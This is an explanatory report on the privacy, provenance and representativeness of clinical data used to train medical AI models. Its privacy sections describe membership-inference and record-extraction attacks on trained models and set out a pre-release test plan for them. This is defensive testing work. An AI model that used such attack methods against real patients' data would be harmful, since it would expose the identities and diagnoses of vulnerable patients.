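A model can reveal little about its patients on average and still expose a few of them. To measure this, Knolle's team trained 200 models for each of seven medical datasets, each model on a random half of the patients, then tried to tell from the models' confidence whether a given patient had been in the training half. This attack did little better than guessing on average, but it was nearly perfect for a small number of patients. In an emergency-department dataset, the most vulnerable 1% of records included 126% more records from patients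 on Medicaid, the insurance programme for people on low incomes, than their share of the dataset would predict. Records from Black patients were 31% more common than expected, and those from cancer patients 18%.

Larger models were riskier. On a dataset of skin images, no patient had an AUC of 0.95 or more with the smallest model, but one in ten did with a much larger one. The larger model was also much better at diagnosis, so choosing the small one to protect privacy would mean worse diagnoses for patients.

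*A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) argues that the danger is overstated, because an inference threatens privacy only if it is unequivocal, which membership attacks rarely are, and because the attacks work best on overfitted models that nobody would want to deploy. Knolle's results weaken the second argument, since the team took steps to prevent overfitting and still found exposed patients. The first argument is still persuasive. Knolle's team could compare a hundred models trained on a patient's data with a hundred trained without it, whereas an attacker has one target model and already needs at least part of the patient's record.

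Attacks are getting easier to run, though. Knolle's team also attacked two public chest X-ray models using only one other ready-made model for comparison, and reached AUCs of 0.61 and 0.65. The training and comparison images came from different hospitals, so the attack may have worked partly by detecting differences between the hospitals. This is a modest risk for a model trained on a general population, but a developer should take it seriously for one trained on people with HIV.

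### When a training patient comes back

Memorisation can also make a model less safe. Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026), in *Memorisation bias in medical AI*, compared models trained on a patient's old records with models that were not, and tested both on that patient's later records. Most predictions barely differed, but in some cases the predicted probability of a condition differed by more than 70 percentage points. When a patient returned with a new illness, models trained on the earlier healthy records were more likely to miss it. When the patient's health had not changed, the same models looked more accurate than they were.

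Some effects appeared in records made more than 25 years after the training data. Results varied widely by type of model. In emergency-department data, a random forest, a common method for tabular data, gave significantly different predictions for 2.25% of later records, compared with 0.04% for logistic regression.

A hospital that trains a model on its own patients and then uses it on them should worry about this even without an attacker. It can't easily exclude the returning patients, because de-identification has removed the information that would identify them.

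### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one patient can change the trained model. Let D and D′ be two sets of training data that differ only in that one of them includes Ruth, and let M be the training method, which has some randomness in it. M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

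A small ε means the results would be almost equally likely with or without Ruth's data. The term δ allows for a small chance that this limit fails. Jagannatha's team recommends keeping δ below one divided by the number of records.

With δ = 0, whatever an attacker sees can multiply the odds that Ruth is in the data by at most e^ε. Suppose the attacker initially thinks there is a 1% chance that she is, which is odds of 1 to 99, or 0.0101. With ε = 1, the odds can rise to at most 0.0101 × 2.718 = 0.0275, which is a probability of 0.0275 ÷ 1.0275, or about 2.7%.

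| ε | Odds multiply by at most | A 1% belief can rise to at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% |
| 3 | 20 | 17% |
| 5 | 148 | 60% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 97% |

A seller who calls a model "differentially private" without giving ε has promised very little. Miranda and colleagues, for example, tested word-replacement methods with ε as high as 1,024, though they acknowledge that the theoretical guarantee weakens above 10.

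A buyer should also ask whether ε applies to each record or each patient. If ε = 1 applies to each X-ray, the guarantee for a patient with five X-rays in the data is a weaker ε = 5. Knolle's team saw this effect at ε = 1 per record, where the attack did better against a few patients than the guarantee seemed to allow.

The usual way to train with differential privacy is to cap how far each record can move the parameters and add random noise to every adjustment. Jagannatha's team found that this cut most measured leakage below 1%, while the models still gained from training on clinical text. Differential privacy doesn't hide general facts that the model learns. If the model learns that most people with scleroderma have scarred lungs, anyone who knows that Ruth has scleroderma can guess that her lungs are scarred, whether or not her record was in the training data.

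The loss of accuracy from differential privacy varies widely. *Differential Privacy for Deep Learning in Medicine* (2025), a review of the research, found that models can maintain their performance on well-structured imaging tasks, but that performance often drops severely under strict privacy, particularly for complex or under-represented kinds of data. The losses also differed between patient groups, which most studies did not check for. *From Statistical Disclosure Control to Fair AI* (2026) gives a non-medical example in which a logistic regression's accuracy fell from 83.8% to 62.6% at the very strict setting of ε = 0.1.

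Small groups lose more accuracy because the noise is about the same size however many patients there are. Publishing a simple count with ε = 0.1 typically adds an error of about ten patients. That is 0.1 percentage points for 10,000 people with pneumonia but 20 points for 50 people with scleroderma, which could hide a pattern altogether. A protected model is therefore likely to work worst for patients with rare conditions, who most need protection.

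### Synthetic records

Some developers train a generator on real records and share its output, known as synthetic data, instead of the originals. Synthetic records are not meant to describe real people, but they can still reveal a patient's identity if the generator has copied its training data.

Image generators have often reproduced scans they were trained on. In *Unconditional Latent Diffusion Models Memorize Patient Imaging Data* (2024), Dar, Seyfarth and colleagues trained diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into pictures, on heart CT scans, knee and brain MRI scans and chest X-rays. They counted a synthetic image as a copy if it was closer to a training image than 95% of training images were to their nearest match in a separate set of real scans. On average, 68.7% of the synthetic images were copies, and the generators had memorised 37.2% of the training images.

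The definition of a copy includes rotated or slightly altered versions, and some copies of knee scans had lost the fine detail. This definition also produces some false alarms, though far too few to explain copying rates this high. Larger datasets, smaller models and varied versions of the training images all reduced copying, and training for too long increased it. The CT generators, trained on only 242 scans, did worst, with 83% to 92% of their output copied. *Beware of diffusion models for synthesizing medical images* (2023) also warns about generators trained on few patients, and says large-scale copying is less likely with a collection of 112,120 X-rays.

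Sellers of synthetic records often offer a privacy score as reassurance. *Synthetic EHR Generators Should Be Audited Like LLMs* (Stibbe, Ramnarayan and Faisal, 2026) compared four well-known generators of health records, all of which came with a "membership inference" result. The results were all averages. Each used a different measure, so a buyer can't rank the generators by their scores. For instance, one measure ignored the order of events in a patient's history, and another compared records position by position.

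Synthetic data can also lose rare cases. The record model in Tonekaboni's 2025 tests produced uncommon codes less often than they occurred in the real data. A synthetic version of Ruth's hospital might contain no one with scleroderma, or one patient with scleroderma whose record closely resembles Ruth's. Neither version would help a developer whose model mistakes scarred lungs for pneumonia. Synthetic records are good for writing and testing software before the real data arrives, but a developer should measure a medical model's accuracy on real patients. If the generator was trained with differential privacy, the records it produces have the same privacy guarantee and the same losses for small groups.

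### A test plan before release

The developer should plan these tests before training, because some of them need patients whom the model has never seen.

1. Decide who will use the model and what they could know. Tonekaboni, Stempfle and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Patient Privacy in Clinical Foundation Models*, recommend judging a leak by what the attacker needs to know to cause it and how sensitive the result is. Anyone who downloads the parameters can test them without limit, while a hospital can log and restrict queries to a model on its own system.
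2. Split the data by patient, not by record, and hold back a group that resembles the training patients in age, sex, illness and length of history. Remove duplicate records and pasted text. Train an extra copy of the model with canaries if the budget allows.
3. Try to make the model reproduce records, starting with public facts and adding appointment details and then fragments of real notes. Search the training data for each suspicious passage, because language models sometimes produce near-identical text by coincidence. Count standard wording separately.
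4. Ask for sensitive diagnoses after removing direct clues from the prompt, such as HIV medicines. Compare training patients with the held-back group, and count only the difference as leakage.
5. Run a membership attack and report results for each patient as well as the average. Look separately at people with diagnoses that occur only once, people over 85, and the groups that Knolle's team found to be most exposed.
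6. Run the same tests on a deliberately overtrained copy. If they find nothing there, they are too weak to clear the real model.
7. Repeat the tests after any further training. Li's team found that up to 87% of the text a model had memorised was still there after developers trained it for a new task.

For the fifth step, *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* (2025) recommends reporting how many members (patients in the training data) an attack finds while wrongly flagging very few non-members. Suppose an attack flags 1% of members and 0.01% of non-members. In a test with 10,000 of each, it would flag 100 members and one non-member, so about 99% of its flags would be correct. In a population of a million people that includes 10,000 members, it would flag 100 members and 99 non-members, so only about half would be correct. The developer should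 report the result for a realistic population as well as for the test.

Training 200 models, as Knolle's team did, is too expensive for many developers. They can instead attack the finished model with one or two comparison models and spend the savings on checking the patients who look most exposed.

The developer should set limits before seeing the results. For example, the developer might refuse to release a model that reproduces any patient's name or links a held-out clue to a diagnosis, but accept weak canary recall in a model that only one hospital will use. If the model fails, the developer can remove repeated text from the training data, use a smaller model, train with differential privacy or restrict access. Filtering names from the output is a weaker remedy, especially if outsiders can download the model and remove the filter.

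A failed test may also have legal consequences. Tonekaboni's 2026 paper suggests that evidence that a model reproduces patient information could cast doubt on whether a hospital still meets Safe Harbor's "actual knowledge" condition, although the law is unsettled. A seller may therefore prefer not to test, so a buyer should make testing a condition of the licence and agree in advance who pays for retraining.

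## Checking where the records and labels came from

A model can pass every privacy test and still be wrong about patients because its training records were not what the developer believed. The developer of the pneumonia model therefore needs to trace each kind of record, and any data later joined to it, back to the person who first wrote it down. Few sellers can document all of this, and the harm depends on which part is missing.

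### Records nobody can trace

Alexander Gibson, a doctoral student in Australia, was looking for data to build prediction models when he came across many health datasets on Kaggle, a website where people share data and compete to analyse it. He tried to find out where the datasets had come from and found nothing, according to Retraction Watch's *‘Comically bad’ datasets used to train clinical models for stroke and diabetes* (2026).

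Gibson, White and colleagues (2026) examined two of these datasets, one on stroke and one on diabetes, in *Evidence of unreliable data and poor data provenance*. They applied nine provenance questions from the reporting checklist in Collins, Moons and colleagues' *TRIPOD+AI statement*. Both datasets scored 0 out of 9, according to Gibson's university, QUT (2026). The team could not establish when, where, why or how the data were collected, or whether the patients were real.

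Even so, researchers had published 125 studies of prediction models built on the two datasets. The team found evidence that clinicians had used three of the models. A medical device patent cited one, and 86 review articles cited the models. Journals have since retracted seven of the articles. Kaggle told the team that the datasets did not break its policies, according to The Medical Republic's *AI stroke, diabetes tools built on dodgy datasets*.

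This evidence doesn't prove that the data are fake, but if someone generated the records with a program, a model trained on them has learned the program's rules and nothing about strokes. The usual test on held-back records would not reveal this, because those records would follow the same rules.

People who know where a dataset came from can see why it may be unsuitable. *Quantifying the imputation paradox and XAI inconsistency in multi-source diabetes prediction* reports that 71% of diabetes prediction studies from 2018 to 2023 used one set of 768 records, which researchers collected from Pima women in Arizona in the late 1980s. Anyone who knows that can guess that models trained on these records will do worse in other populations, and their AUC did fall by 0.06 to 0.11. Nobody could make such a guess about the Kaggle files, because their origin is unknown.

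### Records written to get paid

Ruth's pneumonia code came from a billing office, which follows its own coding rules. If an American hospital doctor writes "probable pneumonia" at discharge, the coder records pneumonia as if it were confirmed. In an outpatient clinic, the coder has to record the symptoms instead, such as a cough and fever. A dataset that pools hospital and clinic codes therefore gives different labels to patients whose doctors were equally unsure.

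Payment also changes which diagnosis code hospitals list first. Medicare generally pays a hospital more for a stay with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, than for one with pneumonia, and many patients have both. Lindenauer and colleagues (2012), in *Association of Diagnostic Coding With Trends in Hospitalizations and Mortality of Patients With Pneumonia*, found that American admissions with pneumonia as the main diagnosis fell by 27% between 2003 and 2009, while admissions with sepsis as the main diagnosis and pneumonia as a secondary one nearly tripled, from 0.4 to 1.1 per 1,000 people. The fall was less than half as large when the team counted both groups plus pneumonia patients whose main code was respiratory failure.

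Some of this may reflect doctors getting better at recognising sepsis. Either way, a developer who used the main diagnosis as the label would mark many of the sickest pneumonia patients as "no pneumonia", and the model would learn to miss the people who most need treatment.

### Records obtained under a false purpose

American hospitals exchange identifiable records through two national networks, Carequality and TEFCA, so that doctors can see what care a patient received elsewhere. The networks handle almost a billion exchanges a month, and a participant needs only basic details such as a name and address to get someone's record, according to The HIPAA Journal's *Epic Sues Health Information Exchange Network Alleging Improper Record Access*.

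In January 2026 Epic and four health care organisations sued Health Gorilla, a company that connects others to the networks, and several of its clients. In Epic's *What you put up with is what you stand for*, the plaintiffs allege that the clients posed as treatment providers to get nearly 300,000 records and marketed them to lawyers looking for people to join mass lawsuits. One warning sign in the complaint, described in TechTarget's *Epic v. Health Gorilla*, is that a company called RavillaMed allegedly took more than 17,000 records from Epic's customers in August 2025 and 10,000 more in October but sent far fewer back, which is odd for a company treating patients.

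The alleged buyers were law firms, but an AI developer could still end up with such records through a broker. Checking a random sample would not reveal how they were obtained, because the charts are genuine. The collection would probably over-represent illnesses that people sue about. The plaintiffs also allege that some defendants added worthless documents to patients' records to look as if they were providing care. If they did, the hospitals now hold those documents too and could unknowingly sell them.

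Health Gorilla denies the allegations. It says it suspended the connections as soon as it learned of the concerns, and that Epic is using the courts to limit competition. Its motion to dismiss argued that the plaintiffs should have used existing contractual processes to settle the dispute, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Health Gorilla files motion to dismiss lawsuit filed by Epic, health systems*. LlamaLab, another defendant, says it has never sold patient data.

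One defendant, GuardDog Telehealth, admitted in March that it had spent its whole existence requesting and summarising records and providing them to law firms. The court barred it from both networks on 20 March and ordered it to delete what it had obtained from them, according to OPEN MINDS's *GuardDog Telehealth Judgment & Permanent Injunction Bar Access To TEFCA, Carequality*. In a joint statement with Health Gorilla, GuardDog also said that the patients had authorised the requests and that its services were for treatment, which is hard to reconcile with its admission. Health Gorilla says GuardDog told it the same thing in 21 recorded meetings, which mainly shows that asking a customer about its purpose proves little.

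Access logs can also be misleading. The complaint accused a company called SelfRx of taking more than 100,000 records. Its founder testified to requesting the records of 21 patients, and the company says it doesn't know who took the others. Epic dropped its claims against SelfRx in June (Olsen, 2026, *Epic dismisses claims against SelfRx in medical record misuse lawsuit*). UPMC, a Pittsburgh hospital group, didn't know that outsiders might have improperly obtained its patients' records until Epic told it, according to Fierce Healthcare's *GuardDog Telehealth, Epic reach agreement in ongoing fraud lawsuit over health records*.

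The case against the remaining defendants is unresolved. On 7 August 2026 the Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation's *Transfer Order* (2026) gathered nine class actions by patients before one federal judge in Florida. The panel said it intended to send Epic's suit there as well, though the parties may object. The open questions include who received the records and whether Health Gorilla knew what its customers were doing.

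A developer should ask for the legal basis of every transfer of the records, starting with the hospital's, and refuse records that any supplier obtained through an exchange network for "treatment" unless that supplier treats patients. If a court orders the records deleted after training, the developer may also have to retrain the model.

### Changes before delivery

Sellers usually clean records before delivery, and some kinds of cleaning destroy information. If a seller fills in missing white-cell counts with the hospital's average, the developer can no longer tell which patients had no test. Whether a patient was tested is a useful clue, because doctors tend to order tests for patients they are worried about.

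Other changes make a model look better than it is. If only 50 of 1,000 patients have a disease, a common remedy is to add invented patients with the disease, whose values lie between those of two real ones. If a seller does this before the developer splits the file into training and test sets, some invented patients in the training set will be blends of real patients in the test set, so the model trains partly on test data. *Quantifying the imputation paradox* cites an audit of medical papers in which processing before the split raised the AUC by up to 0.05, enough to make the worse of two models look better. A buyer should ask for the original values and the program that changed them, and do its own balancing after the split.

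### Datasets made of other datasets

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers had few scans of infected patients, so they merged public collections. Some shared the merged collections under new names, and others then merged those again. Roberts and colleagues (2021), in *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate for COVID-19*, called the results "Frankenstein datasets". They screened 2,212 papers and preprints from 2020, examined 62 in detail, and judged none of the models in those 62 fit for clinical use.

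One problem was that the same image could arrive by two routes and end up in both the training and the test data. Suppose a model is right on 70% of images from new patients and on all of its training images. If 200 of the 1,000 test images are copies of training images, it will score (200 × 100% + 800 × 70%) ÷ 1,000, or 76%. If half are copies, it will score 85%.

Merging also hid the patients' ages. Several teams compared adults with COVID-19 to pneumonia patients from a popular public collection, apparently without realising that those patients were children aged one to five. A model could do very well on such data by telling adults from children.

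Researchers kept publishing anyway, and *Creating strong predictive models in oncology* counts over 1,000 papers that tried to predict COVID-19 infection from chest X-rays with deep learning. Overlap remains common in other medical data. Of the public datasets that NORC reviewed for ASPE, about two-thirds contained real records, and about half of those were subsets of one another. A developer who trains on one and tests on another may be testing on some of the same patients used in training. For the same reason, *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction*, a review of kidney models, did not count repeated tests on one public dataset as independent replication.

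Comparing files byte by byte finds exact copies but misses an image that someone has resized or saved in another format. A model that recognises the same person in two chest X-rays, like the one Packhäuser's team built, could catch those copies. Matching patients this way is close to re-identification, so the licence should expressly allow the developer to search for duplicates.

### Labels that measure something else

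A label can be unsuitable for training even when it was recorded correctly. Doctors diagnose chronic kidney disease partly from a formula that combines a blood test, creatinine, with the patient's age and sex. If a developer uses that formula to create the label and then gives the model creatinine, age and sex as inputs, the model can predict the label by reproducing the formula. *Applications of Machine Learning for Early Diagnosis and Prognosis*, a review of 57 publications on kidney disease, found several models with this circularity, some with reported accuracy close to 100%. It also found models whose labels did not follow the accepted clinical definition, many of them built on one popular public dataset.

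In other cases the label came from the patients. *Artificial Intelligence Algorithms for Early Detection and Risk Stratification* describes a diabetes model with an AUC of 0.96 in its original data and 0.90 elsewhere, the highest in that review. Its label was whether people said they had diabetes. Many people with early diabetes don't know they have it, so the model may be good at finding people already diagnosed but poor at finding the undiagnosed people that screening is meant to find.

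In the best-known case, American health systems used a commercial algorithm to choose patients for extra help, such as more time with nurses. Its developers had trained it to predict each patient's medical costs, which appear in insurance claims for nearly everyone and tend to be higher for sicker people. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, checked its scores against the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one teaching hospital.

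The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. But at the score that led to automatic enrolment, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and white patients had 3.8. Care for Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of illnesses, partly because Black patients had less access to care. The algorithm therefore in effect counted lower spending as better health. The researchers calculated that removing the gap in illness at each score would raise the Black share of automatically enrolled patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

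The algorithm's maker repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same pattern. At the same scores, Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions in total than white patients. The company and the researchers tried a label that combined health with cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. New York's insurance and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth, whose subsidiary Optum sold the algorithm, asking it to show that the product did not discriminate or to stop using it.

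Adding more Black patients to the training data would not have helped, because their costs were recorded accurately. The fix needed only a different label from the data the company already had. A developer pricing clinical data should check which outcomes it contains before considering its size. A dataset with costs and no measure of health can train a good cost model, but the developer can't tell from the model's accuracy that they are using it for the wrong purpose.

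### Notes that software drafted

The doctor's note used to be the part of the chart that came most directly from a person, but many hospitals now use AI tools like Abridge to draft it. The doctor then signs the draft, with or without editing it. The usual export doesn't mark which words came from the software, so a buyer who gets de-identified notes from an aggregator sees only that a doctor signed them.

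Notes drafted by software contain their own errors. Asgari and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs for medical text summarisation*, had clinicians compare 450 drafted notes with transcripts of the consultations. Of 12,999 sentences in the notes, 191 (1.47%) had no support in the transcript, or about four for every ten notes. The clinicians rated 84 of those as major errors. The software also left out 3.45% of the transcript sentences that the clinicians checked. Human notes contain errors too, and the study didn't measure how many of the software's errors a doctor would have corrected before signing.

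A more serious problem arises if later models train on these notes and draft the next ones. Language models favour common phrasing and findings, so each round tends to lose some of the unusual ones. Chance alone can also remove a rare finding. If one note in 1,000 mentions a rare sign and a developer trains on 2,000 notes, the chance that none of them mentions it is 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 14%. A later model trained only on this model's output then can't recover the sign.

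*AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (2026) tested repeated training on AI-generated medical text, radiology reports and images. Without human checks, rare but dangerous findings such as a collapsed lung disappeared from the output, and the models wrote reassuring reports about patients who had them. The rate of false reassurance tripled to 40%. Doctors who didn't know where the notes came from judged the text clinically useless after two generations. Adding more synthetic data did not prevent this, but mixing in real data and filtering for quality preserved variety.

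In real hospitals, models would not train only on their own output, because doctors correct drafts, new patients keep arriving, and old notes stay in the archive. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser and colleagues, 2024) found that models stayed stable when developers added synthetic data to the original real data instead of replacing it. Over the next few years, the likelier harm is that notes will gradually become more alike and less often include details that nobody said aloud, such as what the doctor felt when pressing on the abdomen.

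A buyer can limit this by asking when each clinic started using a drafting tool and whether the hospital keeps the drafts, since comparing a draft with the signed note shows what the doctor changed. The buyer should also keep a test set of notes from before the clinic adopted the tool, or notes that clinicians have checked against the visit. For Ruth's stay in February 2025, the hospital and the clinic that had referred her might well give different answers.

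### What to demand, and who requires it

The seller should supply the documents below before the final payment, for each institution that contributed records.

| What to trace | Document to ask for | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Original recording | Hospital, department, years, software and machines | The seller can name only another seller |
| Purpose | Why staff filled in each field, and the coding rules at the time | A code becomes much more common in one year |
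| Acquisition | The contract, permission or consent for every transfer | "Treatment" requests from a company with no patients |
| Changes | Original values, a list of steps and the program that made them | No missing values at all |
| Joins | Every source dataset, and the result of a search for duplicates | Two sources share a parent collection |
| Labels | Who assigned them, their instructions and how often they agreed | Someone calculated the label from the model's inputs |
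| Drafted notes | The tool, its version and its start date at each clinic | Notes change style from one month to the next |

Much of this comes from existing templates. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2021) proposed that every dataset come with answers to standard questions about why and how it was created, how it was processed, and who maintains it. STANDING Together, an international project on health data, published 29 recommendations in 2024 after consulting more than 350 people in 58 countries. Under these, data suppliers should describe the data's origins and limits, including which patient groups are missing, and developers should report how they dealt with those limits. Both templates are voluntary and neither requires anyone to verify the answers, so a seller could fill in a datasheet for the Kaggle stroke file without resolving the doubts about it.

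Article 10 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems, which include most AI medical devices that need an outside safety assessment, to manage their training data. This covers the data's origin, the original purpose of collecting any personal data, and steps such as labelling, cleaning and combining. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. The Act as passed in 2024 applied these duties to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, to 2 August 2028 at the latest, so developers should check the current text. They should collect the evidence now either way, because a hospital is unlikely to be able to reconstruct in 2028 which notes its software drafted in 2025.

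American law requires less. Since January 2025, makers of federally certified record software have had to tell users certain facts about any predictive tool they supply with it, such as how they chose the training patients, how well those patients represent the population, and how relevant the data are to the place of use. They don't have to say who sold the records or under what permission. In December 2025 HHS proposed removing these disclosures as part of a wider deregulation of health software, and comments on the proposal closed on 27 February 2026, according to King & Spalding's *Navigating Recent Developments in the Health Information Technology Sector*. If HHS makes the removal final, hospitals will have to ask for the same facts in their contracts, and a software maker that never got them from its own suppliers won't be able to provide them.

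## Checking which patients are missing

Good documentation shows where each record came from, but it can't describe people who aren't in the dataset, such as Ruth's neighbours with milder pneumonia. A developer that wants to sell its pneumonia model to their local clinic needs to know who is missing and whether the model will make mistakes on patients like them as a result.

### Six filters

A patient's record has to pass six filters before a developer can train on it.

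| Filter | Who tends to drop out | What to ask the seller |
|---|---|---|
| Getting care | People who are poor, uninsured or far from a hospital | How the patients compare with everyone living in the area |
| Being tested | People with mild illness, and groups whom doctors test less | How many patients had the symptom but no test |
| Going to a hospital that sells | Patients of small practices, and sometimes whole states | Patients per institution and per state |
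| Having a complete record | Healthy people, and people who change hospitals | Patients before and after each completeness rule |
| Surviving de-identification | The very old and people with rare diseases | Records deleted or merged, by age and diagnosis |
| Meeting the buyer's criteria | Often children, and people who rarely see a doctor | Nothing, if the developer applies the criteria itself |

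Alberto, Alberto and colleagues (2023) write in *The impact of commercial health datasets on medical research and health-care algorithms* that most of the data behind medical AI comes from better-off people in rich countries who live near hospitals and can easily get care. Many American claims databases cover working-age people insured through their employers, and large employers supply more of the data than small ones.

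Among people who reach a hospital, doctors decide whom to test. The review *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in the Diagnostic Performance of AI Systems* describes several American studies in which patients from minority groups were less likely to get a scan. In *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias*, Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues (2024) paired Black and white emergency patients of the same age and sex with the same complaint and urgency score. In Boston, doctors ordered a blood culture, which looks for bacteria, for 10.3% of the white patients and 9.5% of the Black patients. They ordered full blood counts for 63.0% of the white patients and 61.3% of the Black patients. However, Black patients were more likely to get a troponin test for heart damage (19.3% against 17.2%), so the direction of the gap depends on the test.

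Researchers often keep only patients with fairly full records. In *Biases in Race and Ethnicity Introduced by Filtering Electronic Health Records*, Acitores Cortina, Fatapour and colleagues (2025) applied 19 common completeness rules, one at a time, to four collections with about 12 million patients. At Cedars-Sinai, a hospital group in Los Angeles, only 33% of the 4 million patients had a recorded medicine, and only 18% had records spanning six years. Of the 19 rules, 16 excluded Black patients significantly more often than white patients, although in a file this size even a small gap is statistically significant. The rules most often excluded patients with no recorded race, who made up over a third of the file.

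Rules that require complete records also favour sick people, who see doctors more often. In *Hidden in plain sight* (2014), Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues studied 10,000 patients who had received anaesthetics. Patients whom anaesthetists had classed as severely ill had laboratory results on five times as many days as those in the healthiest category.

De-identification tends to remove unusual patients, such as the women over 69 in the earlier k-anonymity example. Developers also often leave out children, whose care differs from adults'. Contemporary Pediatrics' *Pediatric AI devices remain rare, face longer FDA review* (2026) reports that only 4.4% of AI devices on the American market are labelled for use in children.

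Small differences at each filter add up. Suppose equal numbers of urban and rural people fall ill, and each of the six filters lets through 90% of the urban patients and 80% of the rural ones. After all six, 53% of the urban patients remain but only 26% of the rural ones, so rural patients make up a third of the dataset instead of half.

### When missing patients change the answer

A dataset can lack many people and still train a good model. Let X stand for everything the model is given about a patient, Y for the outcome it predicts, and S = 1 for a patient who passed all the filters. The clinic needs P(Y | X), the chance of the outcome for anyone with those details. The model learns P(Y | X, S = 1), the chance among patients who got into the dataset. Bayes' rule connects the two:

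P(Y | X, S = 1) = P(Y | X) × P(S = 1 | X, Y) ÷ P(S = 1 | X)

They are equal only if the last two terms cancel, which happens when patients with the same model inputs are equally likely to be in the dataset whether or not they have pneumonia.

For an example where this holds, suppose 2,000 people have a cough, half of them under 65. Pneumonia affects 5% of the younger group and 20% of the older. The seller's hospital treats mostly Medicare patients, so its dataset includes 10% of the younger people and 50% of the older ones, but within each age group inclusion doesn't depend on pneumonia. The dataset then has 100 younger people, five with pneumonia, and 500 older people, 100 with pneumonia. The overall rate is 17.5%, compared with 12.5% in the population, but a model that uses age as an input still learns the correct 5% and 20%. Its main weakness is that it learned the younger group's rate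 from only five cases.

Now suppose doctors X-ray sicker patients more often. Of the 1,000 older people, they X-ray 90% of the 200 who have pneumonia and 30% of the 800 who don't. A dataset of the X-rayed patients has 180 with pneumonia and 240 without, so a model trained on it that uses only age would estimate their risk of pneumonia at 43%, more than twice the true 20%.

Developers often try to avoid this by including the untested patients and treating them as healthy. In the example, that gives 180 cases in 1,000, or 18%, which is much closer to the true rate. But if doctors X-rayed only 80% of the ill people in another group, the model would learn a risk of 16% for that group and treat its members as healthier than they are. Chang and colleagues fear that the gap in blood cultures could have this effect on models that predict serious infections. They could not measure the effect because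 nobody knows how many of the untested patients were infected.

Giving the model more information can help. Doctors order an X-ray because of a fever, a low oxygen level or a sound in the chest. If the record includes everything they reacted to, and the model uses it, the last two terms cancel again. But doctors also react to things nobody writes down, such as how ill a patient looks.

A developer can't check the condition from the purchased records alone, because they leave out the people needed for comparison. Even a gap within a record can be ambiguous. In *From Manual Search to Artificial Intelligence*, a study of patients with chronic hives, 29.7% of those diagnosed had no recorded prescription for hives. Some may have gone untreated, and others may have had prescriptions that are missing from the record. The researchers couldn't tell which, or in what direction this biased their results.

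Sometimes the selected patients are the right ones to learn from. If a model will read only X-rays that a doctor has already ordered, the relevant risk is the risk among X-rayed patients, so 43% is correct. This holds only if doctors at the new site order X-rays for the same reasons as doctors at the old one.

### Alarms in a healthier population

A referral hospital receives patients whom other doctors were already worried about, so illness is much more common in its data than among a small clinic's patients. Suppose the pneumonia model flags 80% of people with pneumonia (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 90% of people without it (its specificity). The table shows the results for 1,000 patients in each place.

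| | Referral hospital (20% ill) | Small clinic (2% ill) |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with pneumonia | 200 | 20 |
| Correct alarms | 160 | 16 |
| Patients without pneumonia | 800 | 980 |
| False alarms | 80 | 98 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 67% | 14% |

The model has the same sensitivity and specificity in both places, but a clinic nurse who sent every flagged patient to the city would send about six people without pneumonia for each one who had it. A developer who quotes the 67% to the clinic is giving a figure for the hospital's patients.

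The clinic's results could be worse than this, because mild or early pneumonia is harder to see on an X-ray, which would lower the sensitivity too. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* describes an algorithm for diabetic eye disease whose sensitivity fell from 87% in validation to between 60% and 80% in public clinics in northern India, partly because the clinics' cameras took poorer images.

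### Where the training patients live

Stanford researchers Amit Kaushal, Russ Altman and Curt Langlotz reviewed five years of papers that trained deep-learning models for diagnosis. Stanford HAI's *The Geographic Bias in Medical AI Tools* (2020) reports that, among American studies whose patients they could locate, 71% used data from California, Massachusetts or New York. About 60% used data only from those states, and 34 states did not appear. The sample was only 56 studies, and the researchers did not show that the models failed elsewhere. Altman's concern was that where patients live is linked to diet, weather, pollution and much else that affects health.

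Developers can collect scans from many places. *Validation of a Deep Learning Tool in the Detection of Intracranial Hemorrhage* tested software for finding bleeding in the brain on scans from 204 cities in 44 states. Those scans were a test set, though, and testing a model on scans from many places can reveal that it fails in some of them but doesn't improve its performance there.

Worldwide, a few rich countries and China supply most of the data. Health Imaging's *Lack of diverse datasets in AI research puts patients at risk* describes a review of 7,314 AI studies in which 40.8% of datasets came from the United States and 13.7% from China. In a smaller review of 390 studies, *Gender and racial bias unveiled*, China, Taiwan and Hong Kong together accounted for 32%, the European Union for 22%, the United States for 18%, and India and Pakistan for 2%. The ranking depends on which studies the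 reviewers include, but poorer countries are near the bottom in both reviews.

Public scan collections show the same pattern. About 75% of the collections in *State of abdominal CT datasets* came from the United States, Canada and Europe. *From Data Poverty to Data Sovereignty* cites a 2023 review of 110 MRI datasets that found none from low- and middle-income countries. These reviews count studies or datasets rather than patients, so they are only a rough guide to whose scans a particular model was trained on.

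### How large pools compare with the country

Pools of records from many hospitals cover far more places. Cosmos, which Epic runs for hospitals that use its software, is one of the best documented. Epic doesn't sell it on the open market, and only contributing health systems can use it, but it gives an idea of how representative a very large pool can be. *Advancing Real-World Evidence Generation* (Howat, Martell and colleagues, 2026) compared the 298 million American patients in Cosmos with census figures.

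| Group | Share of Cosmos patients | Share of US population |
|---|---|---|
| Under 15 | 13.7% | 18.6% |
| 75 and over | 13.7% | 6.7% |
| Black | 16.3% | 16.4% |
| Asian | 4.9% | 8.6% |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 1.0% | 2.5% |
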